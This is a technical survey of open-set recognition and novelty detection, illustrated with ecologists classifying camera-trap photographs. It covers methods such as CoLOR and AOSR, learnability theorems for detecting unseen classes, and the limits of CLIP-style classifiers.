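The ecologists can repeat this for every threshold and pick one that gives a recall of, say, 95%. If they know only that π is at most 0.3, they can put 0.3 into the formula and get a recall of 47%, which is too low but safe. A guess of 0.1 would give 138%, which is impossible. Using an upper limit for π is safe whenever the classifier flags new animals at least as often as known ones. However, the ecologists will flag more photographs than they need to, and so wrongly reject more known animals.

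The guarantee covers recall only. A novelty score that cannot tell new animals from old ones would satisfy it by flagging nearly everything.

Estimating recall also takes many more photographs when the new species are rare. Sampling errors in the two flagged fractions can grow by a factor of (2 − π)/π in the recall estimate, which is 9 when π is 0.2 and 99 when π is 0.02. When π is 0.2, about 71,000 photographs from each region are enough to estimate recall within 5 points at every threshold with 95% confidence. The same calculation gives about 8.6 million per region when π is 0.02.

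In practice, far fewer examples may be enough. In one set of tests by Liu and colleagues, 1% of the inputs were new, and the theory required about 11.6 million examples. With 10,000, the basic method recognised 91% of new inputs and wrongly flagged 3.0% of known ones, while the ideal threshold would have flagged 0.3%. With only 100 examples, recall fell to 72% and false flags rose to 9.5%. When 5% of the inputs were new, 10,000 examples gave nearly the same recall, with false flags at 0.4%.

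The ecologists' data do not meet the requirement that known species stay the same. Their actual threshold rejects 2% of known animals in the old reserve but 5% in the new region, so it flags 18% of target photographs, rather than the 15.6% it would flag if the rate had stayed at 2%. The formula then gives a recall of 82% instead of the true 70%, because it counts the 24 extra false rejections per 1,000 photographs as newly discovered animals.

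### When known species look different too

No method can succeed without some limit on how the known species change. Otherwise the striped animals might be a local form of fallow deer, and the spotted ones a new species. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that the pure inputs of strong positivity are no longer enough once appearance can change.

The proof uses four kinds of input. In a wildlife version, nearly all leopards in the old reserve appear in clear daylight pictures and nearly all hyenas in clear dusk pictures. A few leopards appear at night as pale shapes, and a few hyenas as dark shapes. Each kind of clear picture contains only one species, so strong positivity holds. In the new region, half the photographs show pale shapes and half show dark ones, and π is 0.5.

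The dark shapes may be known animals and the pale ones a new species, or the reverse. The labelled source and unlabelled target data are identical in both cases, so an algorithm cannot tell them apart. If its error at separating known from new is 0.1 in one case, it is 0.9 in the other. Any algorithm therefore has an expected error of at least 0.5 in at least one case, even though a perfect classifier exists for each.

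Under open-set label shift, this puzzle would not arise. Leopards and hyenas would have to appear mostly in daylight pictures, so a target with no daylight pictures would contain neither animal. The method would reach the definite conclusion that every animal is new, which is wrong for half of the photographs.

Chaudhari and colleagues replace the assumption that known classes have a fixed appearance with two others. The first, overlap of support, is that every kind of known-animal photograph in the target also occurs in the source, however rarely. The second, separability, means in their version that some classifier in the family distinguishes new animals from known ones without error. The pale and dark shapes violate separability because whichever shape is new in the target also belongs to a known species in the source.

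Together, the assumptions make "new" mean "never found in the source", so with unlimited data π is the share of target photographs of kinds that the source never produces. For the fallow deer, that share is 0.3, since only the striped animals have no counterpart in the old reserve. The same percentages gave 0.4 under the assumption that deer kept their appearance and no new species had a dark coat. The value of π therefore depends on both the photographs and the assumption, and the ecologists can't find out which assumption is true by collecting more photographs.

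Overlap is plausible when the mix of familiar conditions changes, for example when leopards in dry scrub go from rare to common. It fails if the old reserve had no scrub, or if its cameras took only daylight pictures and the new ones use infrared. It also fails for many standard benchmarks, such as those that go from photographs to drawings. Zhang, Westfechtel and Harada assume instead that a feature extractor can make each known class look alike in both domains. That allows larger changes in appearance, but the ecologists could not confirm that the extractor had matched leopards with leopards.

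### CoLOR

A natural way to find inputs that never occur in the source is to train a domain discriminator and flag the inputs it most confidently assigns to the target. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this works under overlap and separability, because a new species could only have come from the target region, while a leopard in scrub could have come from either.

With limited data, the discriminator may learn the wrong difference between the regions. Suppose scrub appears in 5% of the old photographs and 60% of the new ones. On 1,000 photographs from each region, a rule that assigns photographs with scrub to the new region makes 50 + 400 = 450 mistakes. A rule that assigns only photographs of the new species to the new region makes 800, because it misclassifies every photograph of a known animal taken there. A discriminator limited to these two rules will learn the scrub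 rule.

CoLOR, the method of Chaudhari and colleagues, instead looks for a rule that flags as many target photographs as possible while flagging less than 1% of source photographs. The scrub rule flags 5% of the source photographs, which exceeds the limit, while a rule that detects only new species flags none. CoLOR trains ten novelty detectors on top of one network, each to flag a different share of the target photographs, from 2% to 45%. It keeps the detector that flags the most held-out target photographs within the 1% limit. The same network also learns to name the known classes.

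The limit does not protect against every shift. If scrub appeared in only 0.5% of the old photographs, the scrub rule would satisfy the limit and flag 60% of the target, three times as much as the rule that detects new species. Overlap would still hold. The error bound in earlier theory for constrained rules of this kind reflects this problem, because it depends on how common something rare in the source can become in the target.

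That theory applies to small models, so Chaudhari and colleagues also give a theorem for models with more parameters than training examples. It assumes a single known class, Gaussian noise and linear scores. Known inputs centre on μ in the source and on −μ in the target, while new inputs centre on −η. Each method chooses the score with the smallest weights that meets its constraints. The discriminator must score source examples at −1 or lower and target examples at 1 or higher, while CoLOR only has to score source examples at 0 or lower. According to the theorem, under certain conditions, the discriminator's AUROC for detecting new inputs is below 0.5 and CoLOR's is above 0.9, with high probability.

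The direction μ separates the source from almost the whole target, and the discriminator has so many parameters that it can memorise the few new-class examples by their noise. It therefore learns almost nothing about η, and gives fresh inputs from the new class lower scores than target inputs from known classes.

The result for CoLOR does not follow from the stated conditions. Those conditions require the length of η to be less than about 1/2,000 of the length of μ, and new inputs to make up at most 1 in 65,536 of the target. The solution that relies on μ and memorises the new examples also satisfies CoLOR's constraints with small weights, and CoLOR's own weights can't be larger. This limits the average score of new inputs outside the training data to about 0.13, while known target inputs must average at least about 0.87. CoLOR's AUROC would then be below 0.5 as well.

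A simulation by Chaudhari and colleagues supports this. When η was ten times as long as μ, CoLOR had an AUROC of 0.94 and the discriminator had 0.51. When η and μ were equally long, CoLOR had 0.09 and the discriminator had 0.01. So the constraint can help, but in conditions unlike those of the theorem, and the evidence for CoLOR on large models has to come from experiments.

### What CoLOR achieved in experiments

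Chaudhari and colleagues created background shift by changing the make-up of the known classes. The indoor scenes with shifting subtypes, described earlier, come from SUN397, a collection of place photographs. Groups of natural outdoor scenes served as the new class. The CIFAR-100 experiments had a similar design. In the Amazon product reviews, the known classes were product categories, the mix of positive and negative reviews changed, and one category served as the new class.

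The main measure is AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the fraction of flagged inputs that are new. A random score has an AUPRC equal to π, so a low value can still be well above chance. Each cell below gives AUPRC, then OSCR, which also counts accuracy on known classes. ARPL uses no target data. uPU, a PU method, subtracts the expected contribution of known inputs, much as the open-set difference does.

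| Dataset (average π) | CoLOR | Discriminator | uPU | PULSE | ARPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (0.07) | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.54 / 0.68 | 0.21 / 0.40 | 0.15 / 0.65 | 0.12 / 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100 (0.07) | 0.33 / 0.59 | 0.24 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.49 | 0.17 / 0.62 | 0.18 / 0.61 |
| Amazon reviews (0.16) | 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.43 / 0.50 | 0.51 / 0.54 | 0.21 / 0.53 | 0.27 / 0.56 |

(An overview table in the paper swaps the novel shares of CIFAR-100 and the reviews. The values here agree with its detailed results.)

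On SUN397, CoLOR had the best AUPRC in 14 of 15 runs. Without background shift, the discriminator scored 1.00 and CoLOR 0.99, so the new scenes were easy to find as long as the known ones stayed the same. With the shift, the discriminator's score fell by almost half and CoLOR's by less than a tenth.

PULSE scored only 0.20 on SUN397 even without the shift, so the change in known classes can't be the main reason for its poor result. New scenes made up about 6% of the SUN397 target data, much less than in the tests by Garg and colleagues, which may partly explain the low score.

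CoLOR's advantage was smaller elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, where every method in the table trained its network from scratch, CoLOR detected the new class best, but PULSE and ARPL had a higher OSCR. On the reviews, CoLOR and ARPL tied on OSCR, and uPU came close on AUPRC. Separability does not fully hold for the reviews, because even a classifier trained with labels for the new category could not identify it perfectly. CoLOR still had the best AUPRC in 21 of 30 runs, so it tolerates some violation of separability.

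Better features also reduce the need for the constraint. On SUN397, replacing the original image network with CLIP raised the discriminator's AUPRC from 0.54 to 0.87 and CoLOR's from 0.91 to 0.95. On CIFAR-100, a method that applies CLIP without source or target data reached 0.74, compared with CoLOR's 0.33. But CLIP's training data may well have included such classes.

Scores depended heavily on the size of the new class. When pictures of babies were the new class in CIFAR-100 and made up about 7% of the target, CoLOR scored 0.35 and the discriminator 0.25. At about 23%, they scored 0.80 and 0.77. Part of this increase is expected, since random scoring would also go from 0.07 to 0.23, but the gap between the methods narrowed too. On SUN397, CoLOR was clearly ahead when the new class's share of the target, π, was below 0.2, and the other methods caught up quickly above 0.3. Below 0.01, all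 the competing methods failed.

CoLOR ranks photographs well but does not reliably estimate π. In five SUN397 runs where about 6% of the target images showed new scenes, the detectors it selected flagged between 8% and 18% of the held-out target images. At 18%, at least two thirds of the flagged images must have shown known scenes. AUPRC does not measure this error because it depends only on the order of the scores. The ecologists would therefore do better to send the highest-ranked photographs to an expert first than to use the flagged share to estimate how many show new animals.

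The ecologists can also test CoLOR before relying on it. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest treating a known class as new and checking how well the method detects it when it makes up different shares of the target data. The ecologists could remove hyenas from the source labels and mix hyena photographs into a test target at 2%, 5% and 20%. This would show how rare a species can be before CoLOR misses it, at least for species about as distinctive as hyenas.

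## What can be guaranteed before any new class has been observed

PULSE and CoLOR learn from unlabelled photographs from the new region. Before those photographs exist, the ecologists have only photographs of the ten known species, so any guarantee needs an assumption about where new species will appear. Most theory for this case assumes that the known species look the same in both regions, so the new species are the only difference.

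### Open-space risk

Scheirer and colleagues gave a formula for open-space risk, their penalty for assigning known labels far from the training data. For a single class, it is the fraction of the accepted region that lies far from known data, in what they call open space:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_B f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 if the classifier accepts x as a member of the class and 0 otherwise. O is the accepted open space, and B is a ball large enough to contain O and the class's training examples. Training minimises R_O plus a multiple of the error on the training data.

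The argument for this formula uses the principle of indifference, which treats all labels as equally likely far from the data because nothing there favours one over another. But no probability distribution is constant over an infinite space, so Scheirer and colleagues compare volumes inside a ball instead. They call the formula "only one theoretical possibility". It does not include a loss function or class frequencies.

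The result depends on how one measures volume. Suppose the software records shoulder height, and every training example of a small antelope is between 40 and 60 cm tall. Classifier A accepts heights from 10 to 60 cm, and classifier B accepts heights from 40 to 100 cm. If everything outside 40 to 60 cm is open space, it makes up 30 of the 50 cm that A accepts, a risk of 0.60, and 40 of the 60 cm that B accepts, a risk of 0.67. If the software stores the logarithm of height instead, the order reverses, with a risk of 0.77 for A and 0.56 for B, although both classifiers make the same decisions as before.

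The risk also depends on how far from the training examples open space starts. If it starts 20 cm from the nearest one, the risks in centimetres fall to 0.20 for A and 0.33 for B. With photographs, one must also choose whether to measure distance in pixels or in a network's features. Photographs of the same leopard at noon and at night are far apart in pixels but may be close in features.

In high dimensions, even a small margin around the training data can bring open-space risk close to 100%. Suppose the training data fill a ball in a space of 100 features, and the classifier accepts a ball with a radius 10% larger. The larger ball has 1.1^100, or about 14,000, times the volume, so open-space risk is above 99.99%.

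So R_O is not an error rate. To turn it into one, the ecologists would have to know how new species are distributed over the accepted region.

### An auxiliary domain with invented unknowns

In *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* (2021), Fang and colleagues make an explicit assumption of this kind and derive an error bound that needs no target data. They build an auxiliary domain, an artificial target with the real known classes and invented unknown ones.

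The construction starts with a distribution U, such as a uniform one, that covers the region of interest. Let r(x) be the density of known inputs at x divided by the density of U. The auxiliary domain keeps the known density where r is positive and adds unknowns at a constant density β relative to U where r is zero. If U is uniform, the added unknowns spread evenly over every place where known species never appear. If half of U's probability mass lies where r is zero, β = 0.5 makes a fifth of the auxiliary inputs unknown.

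The first theorem compares the α-risk (the weighted sum of known-class and unknown-class risk) on the real target, P, with that on the auxiliary domain, Q:

|R_P^α(h) − R_Q^α(h)| ≤ α · (d_u(h) + Λ_u)

The term d_u(h) is the largest difference, over all classifiers h′ in the family, between how often h disagrees with h′ on real unknowns and how often it does on invented ones. Λ_u is the smallest sum of errors on real and invented unknowns that a single classifier can reach.

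This holds because known inputs contribute equally to both risks and cancel. The closed-set proof from the first section then applies to the unknowns alone, with real unknowns as one domain and invented unknowns as the other.

If the family includes the classifier that always answers "unknown", Λ_u is zero, so the gap depends on d_u alone. Suppose the ecologists' classifier has a known-class risk of 6% and accepts as known 2% of invented unknowns but 30% of real new animals. With α = 0.2, its auxiliary risk is 0.052 and its real risk is 0.108. The difference between the two acceptance rates means d_u is at least 0.28, but nobody can compute d_u before seeing a new species.

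Fang and colleagues therefore add an assumption they call realisation for unknown classes. The family must contain a classifier g that separates known from unknown inputs without error everywhere in the input space. For every classifier h in the family, the family must also contain a classifier that outputs "unknown" wherever g does and matches h's output elsewhere.

Every classifier with the lowest auxiliary risk then also has the lowest real risk. Overriding any classifier h with g removes all its errors on unknowns and adds none on known inputs, so any classifier with the lowest auxiliary risk must reject all the invented unknowns, apart from a set of probability zero. It also rejects real new species, because the auxiliary domain covers every place where they can appear. The invented unknowns can therefore look quite different from real ones, as long as they cover all of those places.

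This argument requires a perfect minimiser. Suppose one in 1,000 invented unknowns falls in the region that wolves occupy. A classifier that gives known labels to everything in that region and rejects all other unknowns has an error of 0.001 on invented unknowns, but it fails to reject any wolf.

For finite samples, the theorem bounds how far a trained classifier's α-risk exceeds the best possible. With n labelled examples and at least as many generated points, the bound has the form

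constant · (max{1, β/τ} + β) · n^(−(1−δ)/2) + 4(1 − α)cβ · U(0 < r ≤ 2τ)

The exponent approaches −1/2 as δ approaches zero, so quadrupling the data roughly halves the first term. The constant c is the largest possible loss, and τ is the threshold below which an estimated r counts as outside the known region. The second term accounts for regions where known inputs are rare but present. Lowering τ shrinks this term but increases β/τ in the first. Fang and colleagues can therefore set a small error in advance but cannot remove it, so they call the result "almost" learnability.

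However, the conditions of this theorem contradict each other. It assumes that r belongs to the space of functions generated by a Gaussian kernel. Those functions are analytic, so one that is zero throughout a region must be zero everywhere. But r must be zero wherever the invented unknowns lie, so the theorem, read literally, does not allow for unseen classes. A less smooth kernel would remove the contradiction, but the rate might be slower.

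### AOSR and the even spread

Fang and colleagues turned the theory into an algorithm called auxiliary open-set risk (AOSR). It first trains an ordinary classifier on the known classes and uses its second-to-last layer as the feature space. It then draws points uniformly at random from that space, three for every training example. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, scores how closely each point resembles the training data, and by default AOSR selects 10% of the points as unknown. Finally, it trains a network with C + 1 outputs to classify the training examples correctly and label the selected points "unknown". The weight on the selected points falls as the network labels more training examples "unknown".

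In a test on two crescent-shaped clusters, accuracy approached 100% with 15,000 training examples, and the error fell at about the predicted rate. But the unknowns in this test came from a uniform distribution, as AOSR assumes.

The table gives F1 scores on images, averaged over 11 classes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Softmax is an ordinary classifier, and CGDL is an earlier method based on a generative model.

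| Known classes | Unknown inputs | Softmax | CGDL | AOSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Characters from many alphabets (Omniglot) | 0.595 | 0.850 | 0.825 |
| Handwritten digits | Digits with added noise | 0.801 | 0.887 | 0.953 |
| Handwritten digits | Pure noise | 0.829 | 0.859 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, cropped | 0.639 | 0.840 | 0.798 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, resized | 0.653 | 0.832 | 0.795 |
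| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes, cropped | 0.642 | 0.806 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes, resized | 0.647 | 0.812 | 0.838 |

With digits as the known classes, AOSR did best when the unknown inputs were noise but was behind CGDL when they were real characters. In tests that split one dataset into known and unknown classes, it led clearly on house numbers (0.842 against 0.776) and was about level with the best earlier method on CIFAR-10 (0.705 against 0.700).

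Without the invented unknowns, the average score on the digit tests fell from 0.910 to 0.677. Replacing the isolation forest, a practical substitute, with the density-ratio estimator from the theorem lowered the score from 0.910 to 0.855.

The best weight also depended on which unknowns appeared. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.16 improved the score on Omniglot characters and lowered it on both kinds of noise. The ecologists would have to choose β before seeing a new species.

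A new species such as the wolf is more likely to appear near a similar known one, such as the domestic dog, than in another empty region of feature space with the same volume. Spreading invented points evenly through the space treats both regions as equally likely. When the space has many dimensions, these points rarely land near a known class. If known inputs fill a ball of radius 1 and the points fill a ball of radius 2, the shell between radius 1 and 1.1 receives about 1.6 of every 1,000 points in 10 dimensions. In 100 dimensions, it receives about one in 10^26, so the network gets almost no practice on unknowns that resemble a known class.

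*Beyond the Simplex* (2026) uses a similar assumption. It studies classifiers that represent each class by a direction in feature space, and bounds the rate at which they accept unknown inputs. If the features of unknown inputs point in all directions equally often, the bound shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. By a standard estimate, with ten classes and 100 dimensions, fewer than 4 in 100,000 random directions fall within 60 degrees of any class direction. This guarantee does not apply to wolves whose features point the same way as those of dogs, however many dimensions there are.

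### Why no learner can handle every new class

*GradPCA* (2025) proves that for every detector and every distribution of known inputs, some distribution of new inputs makes the detector no better than guessing. The new class only has to lie where the detector accepts inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) considers tests based on a single number, such as a classifier's highest score. If different inputs can produce the same number, then for some new distributions that number is distributed exactly as it is for known inputs, and the test cannot detect them.

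These results do not settle whether learning is possible, because a learner can choose its detector after seeing the known classes. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied that question in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper. They call a problem learnable if some algorithm's expected excess risk approaches zero as the source sample grows, at a rate that holds for every allowed pair of known and new distributions. They let the novel share π take any value from 0 up to 1.

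The learner sees only known inputs, so its classifier cannot depend on π. To do well for every π, that classifier must be close to the best on known inputs and close to the best on new ones at the same time. This leads to the linear condition, which must hold for every α from 0 up to 1:

min R^α(h) = (1 − α) · min R_known(h) + α · min R_unk(h)

Each minimum is taken over the whole family, so different classifiers may attain them. For a single pair of known and new distributions, when π is unknown, learning is possible if and only if the linear condition holds.

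The bound fails when known and new inputs overlap. Suppose 10% of known-animal photographs and 30% of new-animal photographs are dark silhouettes that nobody can tell apart, while all other photographs are easy. Naming every animal gives no errors on the known ones, and rejecting every animal gives no errors on the new ones, so the right-hand side is zero. But a single classifier has to either name or reject each silhouette. If π is the share of photographs that show new animals, naming the silhouettes adds 0.3π to the risk and rejecting them adds 0.1(1 − π). Naming is better at π = 0.2 (0.06 against 0.08), but rejecting is better at π = 0.5 (0.05 against 0.15). The old reserve's photographs are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which choice is right.

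Because some pairs overlap in this way, no algorithm learns over all possible distributions. Fang and colleagues prove this for any family of classifiers in which at least two separate known from unknown differently.

Removing the overlap may not be enough. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of inputs that they can divide into known and unknown in every possible way. If each classifier accepts one interval of heights as known, the VC dimension is 2. An interval can accept both, either or neither of two heights, but it cannot accept the outer two of three heights and reject the middle one.

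Now suppose known animals are 40 to 60 cm or 80 to 100 cm tall, and a new species is 65 to 75 cm tall. The supports are disjoint, but any interval that accepts all the known animals also accepts the new species. A family that allows two intervals could handle this case, but it would fail if there were three known groups with new species in both gaps. Any family of finite VC dimension similarly fails on some arrangement. Fang and colleagues prove that learning over all disjoint pairs is impossible for any such family, provided that for each input some classifier in the family rejects it, and that there is no upper limit on how many inputs a classifier in the family can accept.

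The result applies to fully connected neural networks of fixed size, which can learn over all disjoint pairs only if the set of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital photographs are finite in number, but with one known class, the network must be able to represent practically every possible division of them into known and unknown. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels.

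Fang and colleagues prove similar impossibility results for the AUROC, even though it does not depend on π.

### Compatibility, and how both sets of theorems can be true

Learning succeeds in more limited settings. If the known inputs come from one of finitely many possible distributions over a bounded space, learning succeeds if and only if a condition called compatibility holds. For each of those distributions and any tolerance ε, there must be one classifier that comes within ε of the lowest known-class risk and, whichever new class appears, within ε of the lowest unknown-class risk.

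With a large enough sample, the learner can roughly identify the distribution of the known classes. Compatibility then guarantees that a single classifier works for all the new classes allowed with that distribution. If wolves may appear and some look exactly like the dogs in the source, no such classifier exists.

The 2021 theorem's assumptions exclude the cases where learning fails in the later paper. Its family must contain a function that perfectly separates known from unknown, which rules out both the silhouettes and the new species between two known ones. Its guarantee is also weaker, because the number of examples may depend on the distribution and a small fixed error may remain. The later definition requires one rate for all allowed distributions and an excess risk that goes to zero.

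The 2024 paper proves a positive result similar to the earlier one. It applies when known and new inputs are mixed in equal parts and the density of the mixture stays between 1/b and b throughout a region of finite volume. If the family of classifiers always contains one with zero risk and has a finite Natarajan dimension (the multi-class version of VC dimension), learning succeeds at nearly the rate 1/√n.

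The upper limit prevents new species from crowding into a tiny part of the space. If the whole region has volume 1 and b is 10, a part with a thousandth of the volume can hold at most 2% of the new animals. The lower limit means the region has no empty places, so any place without known animals must contain new ones. The ecologists could then treat absence from the source as evidence that an animal is new. But the lower limit doesn't hold in a real feature space, where many combinations of features belong to no animal.

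### How many photographs are enough

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call a problem uniformly learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, a single sample size is enough for every allowed pair of distributions. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm itself determines when to stop drawing known examples. It must always stop eventually, but some pairs may require far more examples than others.

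A proof that puts no restriction on the family of classifiers shows that disjoint supports do not guarantee even non-uniform learning. An example using heights measured with unlimited precision shows why. In one region, known animals have every height from 0 to 100 cm, and new ones are taller than 150 cm. A successful learner must eventually stop and accept nearly all heights up to 100 cm, and we can assume it usually stops after 10,000 photographs.

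In a second region, known animals have only 10 billion separate heights scattered between 0 and 100 cm, and new animals have 10 billion other heights among them. A sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain no repeated height, so it looks like a sample from the first region. The learner stops at about the same point and accepts nearly all heights, including those of the new animals. With π = 0.2, its error is about 0.2. A learner that sees more samples before stopping fails in a region with more heights.

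Garov and Chaudhuri show that for every learning rule there is a disjoint pair on which its expected risk is at least π(1 − π), which is 0.16 in the running example. A classifier that never rejects and makes no mistakes on known species has a risk of 0.20, so no guarantee that holds for all disjoint pairs can improve on it by more than 0.04.

Their proof also refutes the 2022 conference paper's conjecture that finite VC dimension is enough whenever the family contains a perfect classifier. In the counterexample, each classifier accepts all numbers from 0 to 1 except one. The VC dimension is 1 because no classifier can reject two numbers, yet the learner cannot find the rejected number from examples of the others. The theorem about bounded densities still holds, because a new class concentrated on a single number has no bounded density.

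Learning is possible under some conditions. The general strategy is to accept an input only if none of the allowed pairs that could have produced the sample puts a new class at that input. This strategy never accepts a new input, so the remaining question is how many known inputs it rejects.

| Assumption | Number of examples may vary with the distributions | One number of examples for all |
|---|---|---|
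| Disjoint supports only | Impossible in general | Impossible in general |
| Known and new inputs at least a fixed distance apart | Possible | Possible if the known inputs have bounded spread |
| Disjoint supports, and known or new inputs have a smooth density | Possible | Possible if the known inputs have bounded spread |
| Disjoint supports, known inputs fill a convex region | Possible in one dimension, impossible in general in two or more | Same |
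| As above, and known inputs have a density | Possible | Possible in one dimension, impossible in general in two or more |

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the known animals' heights lie within a range of 200 cm, and every new species differs in height from every known animal by more than 10 cm. The ecologists can then accept any height within 10 cm of a training example without accepting a new species. To see how many known animals this rule rejects, we can divide the range into 20 cells, each 10 cm wide. If a cell contains a training example, the classifier accepts every height in that cell, so it can reject a known animal only in a cell with no training example.

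If a cell contains a fraction p of the known animals, the chance that a sample of n animals misses it and the next animal falls in it is p(1 − p)^n, which is at most 1/(2.718 · n). Over 20 cells, the expected false-rejection rate is therefore at most 20/(2.718 · n), so 736 training examples keep it below 1% for every distribution of heights in the range. Without a limit on the range, no fixed number of examples could guarantee this, because the known animals could be spread over any number of cells.

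The required sample grows quickly with the number of features. With 10 features, each covering 20 times the minimum distance, the same argument requires dividing the space into about 10^18 small cells and drawing a sample of about 4 × 10^19 examples. Real photographs do not fill feature space evenly, so far fewer may be enough in practice, but this argument would not guarantee it.

The guarantee also depends on the 10 cm gap. If a known species is 40 to 60 cm tall and a new one is 64 to 68 cm, a classifier with training examples close to 60 cm will accept every animal of the new species as the known one. We cannot detect this mistake using photographs from the old reserve.

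Assuming smoothness is an alternative to assuming a gap. Garov and Chaudhuri use Hölder continuity, which limits how fast a density can change: |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K · |x − y|^s. Suppose the known animals fill one interval of heights and the density of new animals satisfies this bound with s = 1 and K = 0.001 per square centimetre. The density of new animals is zero inside the known interval, so at a distance t from its edge it is at most 0.001 · t. At most 2.5% of new animals can then be within 5 cm of the interval, counting both sides. New species can be arbitrarily close to known ones in height but must be rarer the closer they are, so a learner can accept small neighbourhoods of its training examples as known with little risk.

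If the known density is the smooth one, the learner estimates it and rejects heights where it is low. Known animals must then be rare near the boundary with the new ones, so this rule wrongly rejects few of them. Fang and colleagues had left open when learning is possible for new classes close to known ones, and both versions address that question.

If the ecologists know that the heights of known species form a single interval and that no new species falls inside it, they can accept every animal whose height is between those of the shortest and tallest training examples. This rule requires neither a gap nor a smooth density. With n independent examples, the chance that the next animal from a known species falls outside this range is at most 2/(n + 1), so 199 examples give a false-rejection rate of at most 1% on average.

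This simple rule fails in two dimensions, where its natural equivalent is the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the examples. If nearly all known inputs lie on a circle, the hull is a polygon inside it that touches the circle only at the training examples, so the classifier rejects nearly every new example of the known class. If the known inputs have a density, none of their probability lies exactly on the circle, and the hull works with enough examples. But the inputs can be concentrated arbitrarily close to the circle, so no fixed sample size is enough for every such distribution.

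### Learning from positive examples

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why intervals succeed and convex regions fail. It studies learners that are trained only on positive examples and later tested on both positives and negatives. With one known class, this is the same problem as detecting unseen classes without target data.

The learner can accept the inputs that every classifier consistent with its sample accepts. By a classical result, this works with a fixed sample size exactly when the family of all finite intersections of the original classifiers has finite VC dimension. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) uses a version of this criterion.

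The intersection of overlapping intervals is another interval, so the VC dimension stays at 2 and learning succeeds. Half-planes have a VC dimension of 3, but their intersections include polygons with any number of sides, so the VC dimension of the intersections is infinite. This explains the difficulty with the circle. In Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample, each classifier leaves out one number, but intersections can leave out any finite set of numbers, so their VC dimension is also infinite.

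The intersection may lie outside the original family, and a network of fixed design may be unable to represent it. Ben-David and colleagues therefore ask when a learner can succeed if its output must belong to the family. They prove that this requires finite VC dimension and a new property, uniform exterior separability. This property means that for any tolerance η, there is a number M, independent of the sample, such that the learner can always list M classifiers that fit its examples, and at most a fraction η of them accept any given input outside the intersection. The learner can then pick one of them at random.

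Suppose every classifier in a family accepts leopards and exactly one other species, and there are infinitely many species to choose from. A learner that has seen only leopards must still choose the second species. If it picks one of 100 species at random, it accepts any particular new species with a probability of at most 1%. A deterministic rule always picks the same species for the same sample, and that may be the species living in the new region. Ben-David and colleagues prove that some families are learnable only with randomness. They also show that finite VC dimension is not enough even for non-uniform learning, which agrees with Garov and Chaudhuri.

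*Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) shows that the same worst-case limits hold even when positives make up at least a fixed share of the inputs, so knowing that most animals belong to known species does not remove the obstacle. In Valiant's original model, the learner can ask whether an input of its choice is positive, and *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* proves that more can be learned this way than from positives alone, but less than from examples of both kinds. The ecologists could do something similar by generating pictures close to the classifier's boundary and asking an expert whether each shows one of the ten species.

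Ben-David and colleagues cite work by Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis showing that a mild smoothness condition on the input distribution makes every family of finite VC dimension learnable from positive examples alone. The condition applies to the whole target distribution, including the new species, so the ecologists cannot check it with photographs from the old reserve.

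## Unseen classes and models pretrained on web data

The limits on learning from the source alone apply to a model trained only on the known classes. But most image classifiers now build on a network pretrained on pictures from the web, which include wolves, zebras and most other commonly photographed animals. "Unseen" can then mean absent from the source labels, from the list of names the model chooses among, or from the pretraining data.

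| Animal | Labelled in the source | On the list of names | In the pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wolf | No | No | Yes |
| Wolf, once the ecologists add its name | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rodent that nobody has photographed before | No | No | No |

Pretraining mainly changes the features. Web captions use different words for wolves and dogs, so a network trained on these captions has probably learned different features for the two animals, which makes separability more plausible. This fits the results of Chaudhari and colleagues, whose methods detected new scenes better with CLIP features. The discrepancy d may also shrink, because the pretraining pictures show leopards in many landscapes.

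Some gap between domains remains, however. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP, a model trained on biological images and text, on 96 species. It named 89% of animals correctly in clean photographs but 71% in camera-trap pictures.

Pretraining does not change π or the harm a miss does. A classifier that must answer with one of ten names still has an error of at least 0.2 in the new region. If the model has seen wolves before but labels this one "domestic dog", herders still don't get the warning they need. The earlier limits still apply to the unphotographed rodent.

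### How a list of names makes a model closed-set again

CLIP, a widely used image-text model, was trained on 400 million images paired with text. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that the features of each image are similar to those of its own text. To classify an image, the ecologists write a short text for each species, such as "a photo of a leopard", and pick the text whose features are most similar to the image's. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors. Dividing the cosines by a small number, often 0.01, and applying softmax gives probabilities.

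Suppose a photograph of a wolf has a cosine of 0.28 with "domestic dog", 0.25 with "hyena" and 0.20 with each of the other eight names. Softmax then gives "domestic dog" a probability of 95%. If the ecologists add "wolf" to the list and its cosine is 0.31, "wolf" gets 95% and "domestic dog" drops below 5%. The model could already tell the animals apart, but it gave the wrong answer because the first list didn't include "wolf".

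In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested six image-text models on 50,000 ImageNet pictures twice, first with all 1,000 class names and then with the correct name removed, so that every answer in the second round was an error. They then used a confidence threshold to try to separate these errors from the correct answers in the first round. They report that a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers also let through 53% to 69% of the errors, depending on the model. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of the accepted answers correct kept at most 11% of all the correct answers.

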